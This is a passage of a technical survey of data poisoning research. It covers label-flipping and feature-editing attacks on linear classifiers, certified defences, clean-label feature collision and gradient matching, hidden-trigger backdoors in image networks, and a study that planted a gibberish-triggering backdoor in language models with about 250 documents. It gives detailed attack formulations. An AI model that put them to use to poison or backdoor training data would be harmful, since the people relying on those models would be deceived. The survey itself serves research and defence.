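The attack is not clean-label, because it starts from a point with a flipped label and never changes the label back. Biggio and colleagues called the need to control labels an important practical limitation, and noted that a spammer cannot decide how recipients label her messages. Later papers often cite this work as the ancestor of poisoning attacks without mentioning the flipped label. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017), for example, credits Biggio and colleagues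 with the first study of poisoning against classification algorithms, although the earlier attacks on SpamBayes also targeted a classifier. Clean-label attacks built on Biggio and colleagues' gradient method.

The effect was also large partly because the training set was tiny. An SVM with 784 inputs and only 100 examples has little data to determine its boundary. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) criticised such heavily reduced versions of the 1-versus-7 task. In their own tests of that task, the best of four more recent attacks raised an SVM's error by only 2.4 points with 3% poison.

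### Keeping the labels and changing the features

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, attacked SVMs and logistic regression (a similar linear classifier with a smoother loss) without changing any labels. Their attacker can edit only the features, the numbers that describe each example. She can do this to every example in the training set, while Biggio's attacker could only add new ones.

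The name "machine teaching" comes from a related problem, in which a teacher who knows how a student learns designs the best possible lesson. An attacker does the same with worse intentions. In the formulation by Mei and Zhu, she changes the original data $D_0$ into $D$ so as to minimise

$$R_A(\hat\theta_D) + E_A(D, D_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat\theta_D \in \arg\min_\theta O_L(D,\theta).$$

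The risk $R_A$ measures how far the trained model $\hat\theta_D$ is from what the attacker wants. The effort $E_A$ measures how much she has changed the data, and $O_L$ is the learner's own objective. For both classifiers, Mei and Zhu chose a target weight vector $w^*$ and set

$$R_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat w - w^* \rVert^2, \qquad E_A = \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert X - X_0 \rVert^2,$$

where $X_0$ and $X$ are the tables of features before and after the attack, and the second norm squares and adds all the changes. A larger $\lambda$ makes the attacker more reluctant to edit.

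They replaced the training run inside the problem with conditions that its result must satisfy, called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. The slope is zero at the bottom of a valley, and the KKT conditions extend this rule to problems with constraints. If the learner's objective is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no false bottoms, any model that satisfies the conditions is a best fit. The attacker can then write training as an equation $f(D,\theta) = 0$.

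The implicit function theorem, a result from calculus, says how the solution of such an equation moves when the data change:

$$\frac{\partial \theta}{\partial D} = -\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial f}{\partial D}.$$

For example, suppose a learner fits one number $\theta$ to 100 data points by minimising $\tfrac12\sum_i(\theta - x_i)^2$. The slope of this loss is $f = \sum_i(\theta - x_i)$, so $\partial f/\partial\theta = 100$ and $\partial f/\partial x_i = -1$. The formula gives $\partial\theta/\partial x_i = 1/100$, which is correct because the best fit is the average, where each point has a weight of 1/100. The theorem requires $f$ to be smooth and the matrix $\partial f/\partial\theta$ to have an inverse. For logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, this matrix always has an inverse, and its size depends only on the number of weights. The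 attacker alternates between changing the data along the resulting gradient and retraining the model.

For the SVM, Mei and Zhu obtained an even simpler rule. Changing feature $j$ of example $i$ changes the weight $w_j$ at the rate $\alpha_i y_i$ if the example is a support vector, and otherwise not at all. This rule is less exact than the earlier calculation by Biggio and colleagues because it treats the $\alpha_i$ as constants, when they also change. Mei and Zhu also believed that their SVM attack problem was convex, so that gradient descent would find the best attack, but they later told Steinhardt and colleagues that this was incorrect. The word "optimal" in their title is therefore too strong for the SVM attack, which may produce a good solution but not the best one.

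Their first experiment used a dataset of 1,600 wines, each with 11 measurements and a quality score, which they reduced to two classes. The attacker wanted the SVM to classify wine almost entirely by its alcohol content. To get a suitable $w^*$, the researchers trained another SVM on false labels that depended only on alcohol. They used these labels only to define the target, and the poisoned data kept the real ones. The attack brought the risk to about zero with an effort of 370, mostly by editing the alcohol column to make good wines look stronger. A naive attack, which moved every wine to the nearest point where the target classifier had zero loss on it, needed an effort of 515.

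The second experiment used Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails with 57 features, mostly the percentages of particular words and characters. The attacker wanted a logistic regression filter to ignore the word "credit", which is a useful sign of spam. Setting the frequency of "credit" to zero in every email achieved this with an effort of 390. The optimised attack took 232. It lowered the frequency in spam and raised it in legitimate mail until the word no longer predicted either class. Effort has no natural unit, so these figures are meaningful only relative to each other. The optimised attack took 28% less effort for wine and 41% less for email.

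Neither attack aims at availability. The attacker wants one particular weight vector, and the one in the email experiment is close to the original except in its weight for "credit". Mei and Zhu measured risk and effort rather than errors on new wines or emails. But their framework allows other risk functions. If $R_A$ were the negative of the loss on clean data, the attacker would try to cause as many errors as possible while keeping the labels fixed, much like the later attacks that perturb a whole image dataset.

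Those attacks also limit each change so that a person won't notice it, but Mei and Zhu's experiments set no such limit. The effort term penalizes large edits without capping them, and the features could take any real value, so even a negative word frequency was allowed in principle. It is also unclear what a correct label would mean here, because a taster who had drunk the wine would stand by the score even if the alcohol value were changed, while an annotator who saw only the 11 altered numbers could hardly confirm it.

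Their third experiment did alter the labels, which in linear regression are numerical outcomes. The data were the number of days a Wisconsin lake was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. A fitted line fell by 0.1 days a year, and the attacker wanted to hide this warming trend. The best attack changed every year's figure a little if effort was measured as the sum of squared changes, but changed only the final year's figure, by a lot, if effort was the sum of absolute changes. Mei and Zhu suggested that defenders could use such calculations to decide which data to inspect by hand, since the second kind of attack would naturally target the earliest and latest years.

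### An upper bound on the damage

Testing a learner against one attack cannot show that it is safe, because a stronger attack may do more damage. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore looked for an upper bound on the damage any attack could do. Their attacker adds $\epsilon n$ examples to $n$ clean ones and may choose both the features and the labels. The defender discards every example outside a permitted region $\mathcal F$, then trains a linear classifier on the rest. Without such a filter, a single extreme example can sometimes change the model arbitrarily.

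They combined two filters. The "sphere" discards an example that is too far from the centre of its labelled class. The "slab" does the same but measures distance only along the line joining the two class centres. A mislabelled example can pass both if it is close enough to the centre of its labelled class.

The bound itself takes only a few steps. If the training set is large and the model is not overfitted, its loss on new data is close to its average loss on the clean training data. Adding the loss on the poison can only increase this figure, because losses are never negative. The trained model has the lowest total loss on the combined data, so its total is no higher than that of any other model $\theta$. And the poison can do no worse to $\theta$ than if all of it sat at the most costly permitted point. Hence, approximately,

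$$\text{test loss} \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} \ell(\theta; x,y) \;+\; \epsilon \max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal F} \ell(\theta; x,y),$$

where $D_c$ is the clean data. This holds for every $\theta$, so the researchers searched for the one that gives the lowest bound. At each step their algorithm finds the permitted point that costs the current model most, and then adjusts the model to reduce the bound. The costly points it collects along the way make up an actual attack. For a fixed permitted region, the training loss under this attack gets close to the bound, which shows that the bound on training loss is not much too pessimistic.

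They first gave the defender the true class centres, which a real defender wouldn't know. On MNIST 1-versus-7, now with 13,007 training images, no attack they tried raised the SVM's test error above 4%, even with 30% poison, and the certified limit was 7%. On Dogfish, a set of 1,800 dog and fish photographs, each described by 2,048 numbers from an image network, the limit was 10%. Text was much easier to attack. With 3% poison, the error on IMDB film reviews rose from 12% to 23%. Many of the reviews' 89,527 word features are irrelevant, which gives the attacker a lot of room inside the permitted region but doesn't help separate the classes.

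Adding examples with flipped labels had little effect against this defence. The gradient method of Biggio and colleagues did less damage than the new attack, apparently because it got stuck in local maxima.

The safety of the image tasks depended on the defender knowing the true class centres. When the defender estimated them from the poisoned data, 5% poison was still harmless on MNIST 1-versus-7, but 30% raised the error to 40%. On Dogfish, 30% poison raised the error to 22%. The attack moved a class centre sideways, which rotated the slab and let in points from well outside the original permitted region.

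These limits also hold for an attacker who must use correct labels, because she has fewer permitted points to choose from. The successful attacks may depend on false labels, so they may not be available to her. The limits do not cover an attacker who edits existing examples, like Mei and Zhu's. They also rely on approximations and require a convex loss, which rules out neural networks. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) develops guarantees for models trained by gradient descent, and describes concurrent work that certifies a neural network by treating it as equivalent to an SVM.

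### Getting past the filters

The same three researchers, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), then attacked a wider range of filters in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. Each of the five filters removed the most suspicious 5% of every class. Two resembled the sphere and the slab. The other three removed examples with a high loss, examples far from their nearest neighbours, and examples that did not fit the main patterns of variation in the data. The attacker could add 3% poison, again with any labels, and knew the defender's training procedure and the test set.

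Their attacks place the poison in tight clusters. An example with several close neighbours doesn't look isolated, even if the whole cluster is far from the ordinary data. The researchers proved that clustering doesn't weaken an attack on a two-class SVM. Two poisoned examples that have the same label and both incur a hinge loss affect $w$ exactly as two copies of their average would. The attacker can therefore merge all the poison with one label into a single point, so any attack needs only two distinct points, one for each label. This assumes that the permitted region for each label is convex, so that an average of permitted points is itself permitted.

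The fastest attack also avoids the bilevel problem. The attacker first picks "decoy" parameters $\theta_{\text{decoy}}$, which do badly on the test set but reasonably well on the clean training data. She gets them by training on the clean data plus some test examples with flipped labels. Then she looks for poison that makes the decoy parameters the best fit, which means that the gradients of the loss on the clean and poisoned data have to cancel:

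$$\nabla_\theta L(D_c, \theta_{\text{decoy}}) = -\,\nabla_\theta L(D_p, \theta_{\text{decoy}}).$$

Here $D_p$ is the poison and $L$ is the total loss on a set of examples. The SVM version also has a term for the penalty on large weights. Like Mei and Zhu's method, this one uses KKT conditions, but the attacker has already chosen the model, so she never has to calculate how the poison would change it. On Enron, a set of 4,137 emails for training spam filters, the attack took 27 seconds to raise the error to 17%, while an improved version of the gradient attack took 286 minutes.

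The strongest attack raised the error on Enron from 3% to 24% and on IMDB from 12% to 29%, whichever of the five filters the defender used. Error rose less on the image tasks, as expected from the earlier limits. The gradient attack raised the error on Dogfish from 1% to 8% and barely affected MNIST 1-versus-7.

Koh and colleagues say their attacks are "not clean-label attacks", because a human expert would not necessarily agree with the labels. They assumed that the defender has too much data to inspect by hand, so a poisoned "email" could be a set of word counts that no grammatical text would produce. When they only flipped labels, the attack did significantly less damage, so the attacker apparently has to control the features to get past the filters.

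Stronger regularisation, meaning a heavier penalty on large weights, usually made the attacks more harmful when the defender filtered by distance from the class centre. It might be expected to protect the model by limiting the influence of each example, but a heavily regularised model is less able to fit both the clean examples and the poison, so it fits the clean ones less well.

Much of this vulnerability comes from the hinge loss. Koh and colleagues point out that if a learner could minimise the number of errors directly, an attacker who controlled a fraction $\epsilon$ of the data could add at most $\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$ to its error on the clean training examples. With 3% poison that is about 3.1 percentage points, far less than the 21 points on Enron. But minimising the number of errors is computationally very hard, so learners use the hinge loss instead, which lets one badly misplaced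 example outweigh many good ones.

### Why some tasks resist

Koh and colleagues left open why the same attack ruins one classifier and hardly affects another. Suya and colleagues took up the question by running four leading attacks on linear classifiers, with 3% poison and no filter. The labels were again free. All four attacks did about equally well on any given task, but the tasks themselves differed enormously. These are the results of the best attack on an SVM, with two measurements that the researchers used to explain them:

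| Task | Error before | Increase (points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 vs 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6 vs 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4 vs 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

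"Separation" is the distance between the average scores of the two classes. The researchers divided it by the typical spread of scores within a class, and then by the full range of scores that a permitted example could have. Tasks with high ratios resisted the attacks. The error rate before the attack was a poor guide, since the classifier with the lowest error suffered most and the one with the highest suffered little. (For Adult the ratios predict the increase only if one leaves out the examples that the clean model already gets wrong, and the table does so throughout.)

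A one-dimensional example shows why these ratios matter. Suya and colleagues analysed data with two bell-shaped classes and a learner that can choose only the direction and offset of its classifier. They proved that under mild conditions the best poison consists of the most extreme permitted values, $-u$ and $u$, each labelled as the opposite class. Suppose the negative class lies very close to $-1.5$ and the positive class very close to $1.5$, and the attacker puts half her poison at each extreme. A classifier that points the right way has no loss on the clean data and a loss of $1+u$ on each poisoned example. One that points the wrong way has no loss on the poison and an average loss of 2.5 on the clean data. The learner will therefore reverse direction, and get almost everything wrong, once $\epsilon(1+u)$ exceeds 2.5. With 3% poison, this happens when $u$ exceeds about 82. If the classes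 were further apart, the poison would have to be more extreme, and a smaller permitted range might exclude the values the attacker needs.

So there are two ways to make a linear classifier harder to poison. One is to shrink the permitted range. On Enron, a sphere-and-slab filter reduced the error under attack from 34.8% to 28.8%, which is still too high for a useful spam filter. The other is to use features that separate the classes better. When the researchers trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships, using features from a series of increasingly capable image networks, the damage fell as the features improved. Its correlation with each of the two ratios was $-0.98$. However, the image networks had learned from clean data. Suya and colleagues also caution that their results across tasks show a correlation rather than a cause.

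The example also shows how much false labels strengthen these attacks. If the poison at 82 had the correct label, $+1$, it would have no effect, because the clean classifier already gives it a score of 82. More generally, the upper bound limits any attack in which the clean model classifies every poisoned example correctly, since its hinge loss on each is then at most 1. Leaving aside regularisation, the test error after such an attack cannot exceed the model's clean hinge loss plus $\epsilon$, so 3% poison adds at most three percentage points to the bound.

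To do more harm with correct labels, an attacker needs examples that the clean model gets badly wrong. Such photographs may be hard to find, but a spammer can write such emails by filling real spam with words from legitimate mail, as in the dictionary attack on SpamBayes. A linear spam filter like the one for Enron could therefore be vulnerable even to correctly labelled poison, but none of the three studies that let the attacker choose labels freely tested an attacker limited to correct ones.

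## Feature collision and clean-label backdoors: correct labels, narrow aims

From 2017 onwards, researchers extended clean-label poisoning to deep networks. They took a photograph that the network classified correctly and altered its pixels too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to greatly change the features the network computed from it. The label was still correct, but a clean model got the altered photograph badly wrong. The resulting attacks were targeted or backdoor attacks rather than availability attacks.

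### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, wanted to find out which training examples were responsible for a given prediction. Retraining the model without each example in turn would take too long, so they estimated the effect with influence functions, which statisticians had developed in the 1970s and 1980s. Suppose the parameters $\hat\theta$ minimise the average loss on $n$ training examples. If the weight of one example $z$ in the total rises slightly, the parameters move at the rate

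$$-H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta),$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It measures how sharply the loss curves upwards in each direction. An example with a large gradient moves the parameters a long way, except in directions where the other examples would make the loss rise steeply.

The same reasoning shows how the loss on a test image $z_{\text{test}}$ responds to the pixels $x$ of a training image:

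$$-\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_x \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Koh and Liang acknowledge that this is mathematically equivalent to the gradients that Biggio and colleagues and Mei and Zhu had used. They contributed a way to calculate it for larger models. They approximated the product of $H^{-1}$ and the test gradient without writing out $H$, then reused the result for every training image.

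They tried the attack on Inception v3, an image network pretrained on a large photograph collection. They froze every layer except the last, which left a logistic regression on the network's 2,048 features, and trained it on 900 dog images and 900 fish images. The resulting model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of the 591, they looked for small changes to the training images that would flip the prediction. Altering one training image was enough for 57% of these test images, two for 77%, and ten for all but one.

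The changes were so small that each altered image had the same 8-bit colour values as the original. Taken literally, this means that saving the image in an ordinary format would erase the poison, although Shafahi and colleagues describe the limit as two steps out of 255. The pixels moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class, while the features moved by about the full corresponding distance in feature space.

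One altered image could also affect several predictions. Koh and Liang changed a single training image to attack 30 photographs of Koh's dog, and the model's predictions flipped for 16 of them. The altered image showed both a dog and a fish, and the model had been less confident about it than about any other training example.

### One poisoned photograph

Feature collision, the attack in *Poison Frogs!*, does not need to calculate how training will respond. It involves two photographs. The target $t$ is the test photograph that the attacker wants the network to misclassify, and the base $b$ is a photograph from the class he wants the network to put it in. If he wants a certain fish to come out as a dog, $t$ is the fish and $b$ is any dog. With $f(x)$ for the features of an image $x$, the poison is

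$$p = \arg\min_x \; \lVert f(x) - f(t)\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert x - b\rVert^2.$$

The first term is small if the poison has the features of the fish, and the second is small if it has the pixels of the dog. The constant $\beta$ sets how much the second term matters compared with the first. Both can be small at once because a slight change in pixels can move the features a long way. An annotator will correctly label the result "dog". The attacker has to know the feature extractor but does not need the victim's training set.

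Shafahi and colleagues solve the problem with a short loop:

1. Start from the base image, $x_0 = b$.
2. Take a step of size $\lambda$ that brings the features closer to those of the target: $\hat x_i = x_{i-1} - \lambda \nabla_x \lVert f(x_{i-1}) - f(t)\rVert^2$.
3. Pull the image back towards the base with a weighted average: $x_i = (\hat x_i + \lambda\beta b)/(1+\lambda\beta)$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the features are close enough to the target's, or until the loop has run 1,000 times.

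"Close enough" meant a distance of 3 in feature space, the smallest distance between any two training images.

The victim now adds the poison to the training set and retrains the last layer. Before retraining, the network would have classified the poison as a fish. The poison is labeled "dog", so training turns the decision boundary until the poison is on the dog side. The target has almost the same features, so it ends up on the dog side too. The last layer gives each image a score $w \cdot f(x) + c$, so the scores of the poison and the target differ by at most $\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert f(p)-f(t)\rVert$. If the poison ends up further from the boundary than from the target in feature space, both are on the same side. Only the other fish images in the training set help keep the target on the fish side. The boundary turned by 23 degrees on average, mostly during the first pass through the data.

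The attack succeeded against all 1,099 targets, using one poison per target. The median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%. Shafahi and colleagues still had a 100% success rate when they capped the change to each colour value at two steps out of 255, and again when they added cats as a third class and attacked 100 targets.

*Poison Frogs!* warns that transfer learning, which reuses a trained feature extractor for a new task, will not always be this easy to attack. In the paper's main experiment, the last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit every example exactly, including the poison. With far more examples than weights, the unpoisoned fish images near the target might keep the decision boundary from moving.

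### When the feature extractor changes

The attack becomes much harder if the victim retrains every layer. Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a small network that started from trained weights, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. They altered a frog image so that its features collided with those of an aeroplane image, but this time a single poison failed. Retraining hardly moved the boundary in the last layer. It mainly changed the earlier layers, which moved the poison's features back among those of the frogs while the aeroplane's features stayed among those of the other aeroplanes. The collision had exploited a flaw in the feature extractor, and training on the correctly labelled poison repaired it.

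To stop training from separating the two images, they faintly superimposed the target on each base before optimising the poison:

$$b \leftarrow \gamma t + (1-\gamma) b, \qquad \gamma = 0.3.$$

They also used many different bases so that the network could not easily learn a single feature separating all the poisons from the target. With 50 poisons, the attack made the network classify a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time. It also made the network classify 53% of randomly chosen aeroplanes as frogs, and 70% of the 50 aeroplanes that the clean network had classified correctly but least confidently. The boundary still moved by only a fraction of a degree. In the successful attacks, training moved the target's features to the poisons' class.

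It is debatable whether a dog image with a bird overlaid at 30% opacity is a clean-label example. Shafahi and colleagues considered the overlay hard to recognise in such small images, but obvious at 50%. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) recreates the attack and shows a cat image that it made unrecognisable. The original method penalises large changes but sets no limit on them.

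### Surrounding the target

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's feature extractor has a similar problem. He can make the poison and the target collide in a surrogate model, but the two images may be far apart in the victim's network, which computes different features. He can try to make them collide in many surrogates at once, but each has hundreds or thousands of features to match, and Zhu found that the optimisation then tends to leave visible traces of the target in the poison. In one example, photographs of hooks acquired the outline of a fish.

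Zhu therefore required only that the poisons surround the target in feature space; none needs to be next to it. Suppose the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features, with nonnegative weights $c_j$ that sum to 1. A linear classifier's score at the target is then the same weighted average of its scores at the poisons. If two poisons score 1 and 3, for example, a target halfway between them must score 2. Any linear last layer that puts all the poisons in one class must therefore put the target there too. Conversely, if the target lies outside the region that the poisons enclose, some linear classifier separates it from them.

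This region is called a convex polytope, and the attack takes its name from it. With $m$ surrogates $f_1,\dots,f_m$ and poisons $p_1,\dots,p_k$, the attacker solves

$$\min_{p,\,c}\; \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\bigl\lVert f_i(t) - \sum_j c_{ij} f_i(p_j)\bigr\rVert^2}{\lVert f_i(t)\rVert^2},$$

and keeps every pixel of each poison within $\varepsilon$ of its base. The weights $c_{ij}$ may differ between surrogates, so the target can lie in a different part of the polytope in each. Zhu also switched off random parts of the surrogates at every step, which imitates a larger collection of networks.

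In the main test, the victim retrained the last layer on 500 CIFAR-10 images, including five poisoned ship images. The attacker wanted the network to classify a particular frog image as a ship. The convex polytope attack succeeded about half the time or more against most networks, while ordinary feature collision never passed 50%. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three times the usual limit of 8/255.

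When the victim retrained all the layers, a polytope in the last layer's features almost never worked. Zhu then built polytopes at several depths of the surrogate networks, and the success rate rose above 60% against victims that shared an architecture with a surrogate. It remained very low against GoogLeNet, whose architecture differed more from those of the surrogates.

### Two steps ahead

A victim who trains from scratch, starting with random weights, has no feature extractor for the attacker to exploit. *MetaPoison* went back to the bilevel problem and replaced the full training run with its next two steps. Let $P$ be the poisoned images, $\theta_0$ the current parameters of a surrogate and $\alpha$ the size of a training step. The attacker computes

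$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(P,\theta_0), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \alpha\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(P,\theta_1),$$

and then changes $P$ to lower the loss of $\theta_2$ on the target with its false label. He only has to differentiate through two steps, not through thousands.

Poison designed for one surrogate at one moment in its training worked badly on other networks. *MetaPoison* therefore used 24 surrogates at different stages, from untrained to nearly two dozen passes through the data, so that the poison would have to work at any stage. Between changes to the poison, each surrogate trained a little further, and any that reached the end started again with new random weights.

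With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack in *MetaPoison* succeeded 40–90% of the time against networks trained from scratch, depending on the classes and the network, while feature collision never succeeded. Against a network that started from trained weights, *MetaPoison* needed only about 25 poisons in 50,000 images to succeed every time, without superimposing the target on them. The poisons did not collide with the target in feature space, so the attack uses some other mechanism, which nobody designed by hand. It also worked about 15% of the time on a commercial Google service that hides its network and training method.

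The attacker can also choose other objectives. In one variant, poisoned bird images made the network misclassify another bird as anything other than a bird. Someone could use this approach to avoid face recognition later by submitting altered photographs of himself. *MetaPoison* also tries indiscriminate poisoning in an appendix.

### Matching gradients

*MetaPoison* requires a lot of computation because of its 24 surrogates. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) puts the computation for CIFAR-10 at the equivalent of 8,893 passes through the training data. It estimates that the same attack on ImageNet, which has over a million training photographs, would take more than 500 days on one of the team's graphics processors. The paper's own method took less than four hours.

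It starts from a simpler attack that a clean-label attacker cannot use. If he could put the target into the training set with a false label, each training step would follow the gradient of the loss on that example, and the network would learn the wrong answer. He can instead alter correctly labelled images so that their gradients point the same way. Let $g_t$ be the gradient for the target with its false label, and $g_P$ the sum of the gradients for the poisons with their correct labels. The attacker minimises

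$$1 - \frac{g_t \cdot g_P}{\lVert g_t\rVert\,\lVert g_P\rVert}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so the expression is zero if they point in the same direction. The cosine leaves out the gradients' lengths because these vary enormously during training. The calculation needs one trained network, which the attacker can download, and involves only the poisoned images. Koh and colleagues' attack on linear models also fixed the parameters and then shaped the poison's gradient, but its aim was to cancel the clean data's gradient.

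Geiping and colleagues proved that if the gradient of the whole training loss keeps pointing broadly the same way as $g_t$, and the training steps are small enough, every step lowers the loss on the mislabelled target. The attacker can arrange this alignment only for the one set of parameters he has, but the victim's network passes through many others. In their tests, the alignment still stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, while it turned negative on clean data.

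The attack succeeded 80% of the time against a standard network, ResNet-18, trained from scratch on ImageNet with 0.05% of the images poisoned (roughly 600 photographs) and each pixel changed by at most 8/255. The attacker has to account for data augmentation, which routinely shifts, crops and mirrors images at random during training. In a test on CIFAR-10, the success rate was 100% without augmentation and 32.5% with it. With augmentation still in use, the rate rose to 91% when the attacker also shifted and mirrored the images while designing the poison.

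Filters that detect unusual features removed the poisons at a rate close to random guessing. Differentially private training, which adds noise to limit the effect of any one example, worked, but reducing the attack's success rate below 15% lowered the network's accuracy by more than 20 points.

### Backdoors with correct labels

A backdoor attacker who wants a network to classify dogs with a yellow square as cats can keep the training labels correct by adding the square only to pictures of cats. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) reports that this simple version mostly failed on CIFAR-10. Even when a quarter of the chosen class carried the trigger, the success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. The network could already recognise the pictures from their ordinary features, so training gave it little incentive to learn the trigger.

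The solution was to make the pictures harder to recognise before adding the trigger. Turner and colleagues tried two ways. In the first, an image generator blended each picture slightly towards another class. In the second, they used adversarial perturbations, small changes to an image that raise a trained network's loss on its correct label. An attacker normally uses such perturbations to fool a finished model, but here they went into the training set:

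$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert \le \varepsilon} L(x', y, \theta).$$

The label $y$ remains correct, and $\theta$ belongs to a separate network because the attacker has no access to the victim's. The easiest way for the victim's network to fit these pictures is now to learn the trigger. With 75 poisoned pictures, 0.15% of the training set, the second method had a success rate above 50% for half the classes. During training, the network's loss on the poisoned pictures was low with the trigger and high without it, which confirms that the network relied on the trigger.

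Adversarial perturbations worked better than blending, possibly because blending leaves a blurry picture with few features of any kind. A network can classify such a picture by learning only a weak link between trigger and class, which can't later override the clear features of a real dog. An adversarial perturbation adds features of the wrong class, so the network has to learn a link strong enough to outweigh them. Results with random noise fit this explanation, since a little noise helped the attack and a lot ruined it.

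The trigger is still in the training pictures, where somebody may notice it. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, kept it out of them by adapting feature collision. Their poison has the pixels of a cat and the features of a dog with the trigger pasted on it. If $\tilde s$ is the dog with the trigger and $b$ the cat, the attacker solves

$$\min_z \; \lVert f(z) - f(\tilde s)\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert z - b\rVert_\infty < \varepsilon.$$

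A single collision would work only for that dog, with the trigger in that position. So at every step, the attacker draws new dogs, pastes the trigger at random places and pairs each poison with a patched dog close to it in feature space. The poisons' features come to resemble those of patched dogs in general.

Saha and colleagues tested this on ten pairs of ImageNet classes. The victim retrained the last layer of a network on 800 images of each class plus 100 poisons. Poisoning lowered accuracy from 99.3% to 98.2% on clean images, and from 98.7% to 43.7% on new images of the attacked class with the trigger added. The trigger covered less than 2% of the picture and never appeared in the training images. A defence designed to find a separate cluster of poisoned examples detected none of the 100 poisons in eight of the ten pairs.

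Like other feature collisions, the attack weakens when the victim retrains more of the network. In a separate test with poison designed for an earlier layer, accuracy on patched images was 50% when the victim retrained only the last layer and 65% when the victim retrained the last three.

### A common test

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare because almost every paper used its own networks, budgets and training methods. Schwarzschild and colleagues first reproduced four attacks under roughly the original conditions, then changed one condition at a time. Feature collision initially succeeded 92% of the time and the convex polytope attack 88%. When the victim used data augmentation and the most common training algorithm, these rates fell to 51% and 19%. Feature collision succeeded only 7% of the time when the victim's network was given a mirror image of the target. An attacker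 who wants to hide a real object, such as a car, usually cannot control exactly how it will be photographed.

They also questioned the original transfer-learning tests, in which the feature extractor had often learned from the same images that the victim later used for retraining. Their benchmark keeps the two sets separate, chooses targets at random and limits every pixel change to 8/255. In each CIFAR-10 test, 1% of the training images are poisoned. The success rates are averages over 100 trials:

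| Attack | Last layer retrained, network known | Last layer retrained, network unknown | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% |
| Label-consistent backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

A later refinement of the polytope attack, Bullseye Polytope, reached 85% in the first column but only 8.5% in the second. Geiping and colleagues report higher scores for gradient matching on the same benchmark, 30% with one surrogate and 41% with six surrogates of three designs. By either set of scores, gradient matching was the only attack in the table that posed much of a threat to a network trained from scratch. The label-consistent backdoor scored low partly because it depends on making pictures hard to recognise, which the tight pixel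 limit restricts.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also kept the poison fraction at 1% and varied the size of the training set. The success rates changed, but in no consistent direction, so a percentage alone does not describe an attacker's budget.

### Denial of service behind a trigger

Experiments on language models give a stronger reason to count poisoned examples rather than measure their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (word fragments). About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size, even though those documents made up a far smaller share of the largest training set. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase.

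This attack is a backdoor, because the models produce gibberish only on prompts that contain the trigger, although security researchers call it denial of service, a term they normally use for attacks on availability. The number 250 therefore can't be used to estimate how many documents an availability attacker would need. The term "clean-label" also fits this case poorly, because a language model learns to predict the next token and its training text has no separate labels for an annotator to check.

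### Why general accuracy survives

In the dog-and-fish experiment, one poison turned the decision boundary by 23 degrees, yet accuracy fell by only 0.2 points on average. The explanation is that the model has more features than clean training images. A change $\Delta w$ in the weights changes the score of an image by $\Delta w \cdot f(x)$. Keeping the scores of all 1,800 clean training images unchanged imposes 1,800 conditions on 2,048 weights, which leaves at least 248 independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting those scores. Unless the poison's features are a linear combination of the clean images' features, a large enough change in these directions will move the poison across the boundary. The upper bound from the previous section cannot explain the result because it assumes that the model does not overfit, and this model fitted every training example.

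Training may not produce exactly such a change, but it tends towards one. In the influence formula, the factor $H^{-1}$ is largest in the directions where the other training examples vary least, and Koh and Liang observed that their attack altered images in those directions. New photographs of dogs and fish resemble the training images and also vary little in those directions, so their scores hardly change. The target's score does change, because its features are almost the same as the poison's. An unusual target makes this easier still because, as Shafahi and colleagues point out, the boundary can move around an outlier without affecting many other images.

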